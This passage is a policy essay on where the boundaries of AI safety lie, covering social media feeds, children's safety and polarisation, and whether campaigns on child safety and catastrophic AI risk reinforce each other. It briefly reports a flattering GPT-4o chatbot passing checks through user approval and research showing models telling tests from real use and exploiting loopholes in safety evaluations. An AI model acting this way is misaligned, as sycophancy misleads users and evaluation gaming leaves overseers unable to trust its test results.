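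The argument from testing is also less helpful than it looks. Polarisation is currently better tested than harm to children, because the large experiments on ranking studied politics and not children's health. Fearnley and colleagues are right that effects on a whole society are much harder to test, but the same is true of effects on children as a group, including those Haidt and Rausch claim for a whole generation. Both harms involve effects on individuals, which engineers could assess, as well as effects on society, which they mostly couldn't.

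### Does alignment research just improve products?

Some critics think the field's boundary is in the wrong place because commercial interests influence what researchers study. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, Jessica Dai argues that the best-known alignment methods address the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Companies ask people, or another AI, which of two answers is better, train a model to predict the choices, and use that model to improve a chatbot. Dai compares this to a focus group. She also finds Christiano's definition of alignment, an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, suspiciously convenient. The definition assumes that somebody's intentions are known and uncontested, and it offers no protection if they are bad.

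Dai thinks that talk of all-powerful AI distracts people from the earlier decision of whether to let algorithms make important choices at all. Research on algorithms in courts and hospitals already deals with that decision. She doesn't want researchers to abandon alignment, but she thinks anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should take this research seriously.

The GPT-4o episode, in which users' approval helped a flattering chatbot pass OpenAI's checks, supports part of her argument. But she is criticising only one family of methods. Bengio and colleagues describe research showing that models can distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in safety evaluations. Such findings help prevent accidents without making the product easier to sell.

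Including social media feeds in AI safety wouldn't by itself answer Dai's complaint. Predicting which posts users will say they enjoyed is also market research, and many platforms already do it. Research on feeds would avoid the criticism only if it aimed for results that neither users nor advertisers would pay for, such as less hostility towards people who never use the platform.

### The case for a narrow field

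Other people want to define AI safety narrowly so that the term stays useful. After the first international AI Safety Summit, in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and colleagues also quote, compares AI safety to workplace safety. An American agency protects workers from physical injury, but people don't expect it to prevent discrimination or find jobs for laid-off workers. The comparison implies that different people should deal with discrimination, not that it matters less than physical injury.

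This kind of division works if someone else deals with what it leaves out. In the EU, the Digital Services Act makes regulators responsible for feeds, so little is lost if AI safety researchers ignore feeds. Birtwistle criticized the British institute because he couldn't see who would take over the work.

Supporters of a narrow field also prefer problems that engineers can define and test. According to Roytburg and Miller, these supporters object that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics can be too vague to guide changes to a model. This is a poor reason to exclude feeds, because Facebook's engineers knew what they were changing when they cut the weight of a reshare, and researchers can test a change like that on real users.

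The scarcity of researchers is a better reason for a narrow definition. If few people can do technical work on controlling very capable AI, a broader field might draw some of them towards problems that others could handle. Bristow and colleagues report the opposite complaint from people in the ethics camp, that attention to extinction takes money and talent away from harms that are already happening. Both complaints depend on a fixed supply of money and people, but a wider definition could also attract specialists like those behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, who would take very little away from the narrower work.

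Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that a narrow definition of AI safety could also weaken support for it, because people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general if they think the field is only about extinction.

### Six criteria

Behind these boundaries are six different criteria, which people often combine without saying so. Here is how each applies to the two harms:

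| Criterion | Harm to children | Polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Grave for some children, but no threat to humanity | Small measured effects; might make a catastrophe harder to prevent |
| Type of system | Usually a narrow recommender | Usually a narrow recommender |
| Mechanism | Clear when Instagram recommends children to groomers; unproven for depression | Engagement ranking can promote hostile posts, but its effect on hostility is small or undetectable |
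| Timing | Already happening | Already happening, to the extent that feeds contribute |
| Neglect | Courts and legislators are active, but research on ranking is scarce | Many experiments on ranking, but few laws outside the EU |
| Who is responsible | Mainly the platform, which can change its design | Platforms, politicians, publishers and users all contribute |

If AI safety covers only threats to human survival, neither harm is severe enough to count, unless polarisation weakens governments in the way Kasirzadeh fears. Many ethics researchers prioritise the harms of feeds because people are already suffering from them, whereas an institution that studies emerging risks may leave those harms to others for the same reason. Whether a company is to blame is the weakest criterion for deciding what belongs in the field, because a harm can be a company's fault and still need technical research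 into its causes.

Harris, Russell and Altman call feeds misaligned because of the mechanism, but none of the official boundaries above depends on it. The UK institute focuses on serious threats to security, the international report covers general-purpose systems, and the EU has a separate law for platforms. All three men could be right about the mechanism without giving any of these institutions a reason to change its scope.

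A boundary based on the type of system may be difficult to maintain. X's engineers adapted their engagement-prediction model from Grok-1, although it only predicts engagement. If a platform let a general-purpose language model choose its users' posts, the feed would presumably fall within the scope of the international report, even if it showed a teenager the same posts as before.

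## Do campaigns for children's safety and against catastrophic AI risk help each other?

The definition of AI safety also affects who will campaign for it. If it includes harm to children from feeds and chatbots, people who fear a takeover by superintelligent machines can campaign alongside worried parents. Limiting it to catastrophe lets them keep a single message, but they have to win support for it alone. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, describe a small movement already divided between these two concerns.

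Polarisation plays little part in this argument because it is harder to win cross-party support for reducing it. Parents of every party want to protect their children, but a campaign against partisan hostility would soon have to say whose posts were hostile.

### What children's campaigners have to offer

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues for an alliance between the two campaigns. It reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, and that 78% of people in the UK want safety checks on AI products before children can use them.

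AI regulation is popular even when nobody mentions children. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Gallup poll in October 2025 found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But regulation lacks urgency, because people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Concern for children may make it more urgent. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

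An alliance would also need policies that serve both causes. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, told Transformer that AI models should be tested as car seats are. He thinks that if companies had to look for harm before releasing a product, they might also catch models that could help someone build a weapon. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers rules on product design over rules on particular harms. She points out that adults are just as vulnerable as children to a chatbot's flattery.

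Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is more guarded. He is glad that politicians care about children but worries about "a patchwork of different laws". He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that cover every serious risk, including risks to children.

How much the two causes share depends on the measure:

| Measure | Use against harm to children | Use against catastrophic risk |
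| --- | --- | --- |
| Age checks, or a ban on AI companions for minors | Direct, if children can't get round it | None |
| Tests before release | Direct, if testers pose as children | Only if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
| Reports of serious incidents | Shows regulators which products hurt children | Shows regulators when a company loses control of a model |
| Published safety practices, checked by auditors | Useful if they cover children | Useful if they cover catastrophe |

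Oversight developed for children's safety, such as trained auditors, legal access to models and a regulator with the power to delay a release, might also help against catastrophic AI risk. But a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't measure whether it could design a virus.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent for one child's death leading to broader regulation. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act followed. It covers far more than the original complaint, and the government has since extended it to chatbots, but so far it has expanded to other online harms rather than to catastrophic AI risk. Britain's separate AI bill has stalled, and the post calls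 the overlap with catastrophic risk the least proven part of its argument.

### The danger of narrow rules

The policy commentator Anton Leicht accepts that harm to children gives politicians a rare reason to act, but fears they will waste the opportunity. In *AI & Child Safety*, he argues that age limits have failed on every kind of site that has tried them. Children lie about their age, borrow an adult's account or move to a less careful service. When Britain began enforcing its Online Safety Act, downloads of VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose sharply.

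He also expects narrow rules to protect the companies. Once a law requires an age check, a developer whose chatbot harms a child can say that the check worked and that the child or the parents got round it. He suspects companies will support such rules for this reason, and because a quick fix ends the political pressure. Meta's settlement with the states was similarly narrow. It restricted several features for teenagers but left personalised ranking on by default.

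Leicht overstates the failure of age limits. Many children get around them, but a rule that half of children obey could still prevent a lot of harm, and he gives no figures for how many obey. His point about blame is stronger because it holds even if the limits partly work. He wants politicians to use this opportunity to ask how persuasive machines should treat anyone who is easily influenced, whatever their age.

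### Objections from people worried about catastrophe

Some people in AI safety fear what they call a conflationary alliance, in which the members agree on a word but mean different things by it. A parent who demands "safe AI" may want a chatbot that refuses to flirt with a 13-year-old, while a researcher may want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They can campaign together, but the alliance ends once somebody offers either of them what they want.

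In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) similarly criticize protests against AI in general. They argue that the term "AI" doesn't refer to one coherent thing, and that treating AI as a single agent reinforces the hype that gives companies their power. This criticism applies more to vague slogans than to alliances, since two groups that mean different things by "AI" can still support the same clause about audits.

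Other objections concern children's safety campaigners themselves. In one online discussion among people who follow AI safety, a participant claimed that the vast majority of activism for children's safety does great harm. Another agreed that some of the activists' demands were misguided, but replied that they are among the few people who have won restrictions on AI that companies enforce, giving the example of image generators, which companies restrict more tightly than chatbots. That is plausible, though companies also have commercial reasons to avoid producing indecent pictures. Age checks can intrude on everybody's privacy, as Leicht notes, but that is only a reason to oppose particular measures.

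A third group thinks campaigners should talk directly about extinction. They argue that the most helpful policies are radical, such as an international pause, and that politicians will adopt them only if they understand that companies are trying to build machines more capable than any human. They think talk of present harms makes this harder to grasp, because people keep picturing a better chatbot. There is some evidence that talking about extinction works on politicians. The campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used this argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures.

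Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits private persuasion with two other successes, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the UK's safety institute. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Few voters would have noticed, which is the best argument for wanting the public to pay attention to AI policy.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the dispute as of spring 2026. Leicht opposed building a popular movement. He feared that AI safety would become an "omnicause" that took up everyone's complaints, and that whatever law passed would then not address extinction. He also thought a badly run movement could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate anyway, and that the concerns of people who stay out of politics "will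 be left out". John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries most about extinction, wants campaigners to seek out parents and opponents of data centres.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Campaigners for present-day causes are wary too, because many of them share the ethics camp's complaint that the focus on extinction takes attention away from present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including material that sexually exploits children.

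Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments recruited Americans, and the third recruited people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

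The table shows how headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings, compared with the control group. The first result for each question comes from Study 1 or Study 2, and Study 3 repeated every question with 4,800 people. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | First result | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause a catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
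| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger study didn't reproduce it. If anything, reading about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

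This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget present harms, but not evidence about institutions. A minister has limited staff and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect children even if public concern for them stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, also notes that they don't settle whether funding and regulatory attention shift. The result may not apply to children, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasise are bias, misinformation and job losses. Leicht has the opposite worry, that children's safety will displace catastrophic risk from the agenda.

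### Which messages move people to act?

Two studies have compared how well different AI harms mobilise people. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

The other study is a March 2026 randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the researchers had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. They indexed the results so that the most motivating harm scored 100.

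| | American study | British trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most effective | Jobs | Environmental damage (100) |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children | Second | No separate score; harm to relationships scored 38 |
| Extinction | Last | Last (14) |

The studies had similar findings about extinction but about little else. The American study included no messages about the environment, and the British study didn't measure children's safety separately, so neither shows whether children's safety or data centres would lead more people to protest. The British researchers did notice a surge of anger about children's safety in people's written answers during a scandal over Grok, X's chatbot, which people had used to make fake nude pictures.

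The British trial has the better measure because it gave people the chance to act. By the end, over a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if the harm was happening now or affected somebody they felt responsible for. A child in danger from a chatbot meets all of these conditions, so the subject would probably have led people to act, though this is unproven.

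The American study shows only which messages people preferred. According to its summary, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in the results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular line could greatly lower its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, and without it the theme's average was neutral. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so their success probably didn't depend on a single line.

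The post compares the turnout of about 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison exaggerates the gap in support, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest.

Campaigners may not need to persuade people about extinction to win support for measures against it. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, found that Americans backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger controls on exports of AI chips. Liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

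Persuasive messages aren't necessarily accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, acknowledge that a vivid story such as a teenager's suicide may make people overestimate how common such deaths are, but they recommend using such stories anyway. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public* objects to organisations that survey people to find whatever will turn them against AI. The article is openly hostile to the campaigners, but its complaint applies to some of this research. It should trouble AI safety researchers in particular, because they need politicians to believe them about a danger nobody has yet seen.

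### Bills on children and chatbots

American politicians have moved faster on children's safety than on catastrophic AI risk. In autumn 2025 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how seven technology companies' products treated children. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. California passed SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI, the largest companion platform, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. By contrast, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an order in mid-2026 setting up a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models.

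What happened to another Californian bill, AB 1064, suggests that Leicht is right to worry. The original version would have required developers to put their models through a safety audit, which was the part most useful against other risks. Legislators passed what Weiss calls a "watered-down" version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even that in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a total ban on children using chatbots.

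The fight over state AI laws gives the clearest evidence on both sides. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that exempted some laws protecting children online, then rejected it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and others. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Concern for children was only one of the reasons, but it helped protect every state AI law, including those that had nothing to do with children.

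Opponents of state regulation then changed their approach. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child safety protections in place. He made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk. Exempting child safety removes the most popular objection to the override, and parents' groups would lose little if it passed. Concern for children therefore helps protect other AI laws only when an override would threaten child safety laws too.

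### Campaigns that join both causes

Some organisations have begun to campaign together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, which campaign for children's safety online, as well as ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign against catastrophic risk. Trade unions, Christian groups and Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology also signed. ControlAI's signature shows that a group can speak plainly to politicians about extinction and still join a broad alliance.

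The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it. Its five programmes cover policy, technical design, cooperation between countries other than the United States and China, public messages, and markets. None is specifically about children, although the work on policy or messages could include them.

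Signing a shared declaration requires groups to give up very little. The alliance would face a real test if Congress offered a law that protected children from chatbots but cancelled state rules on catastrophic risk. Parents' groups would then have to decide whether to reject protections they had wanted for years for the sake of their partners.
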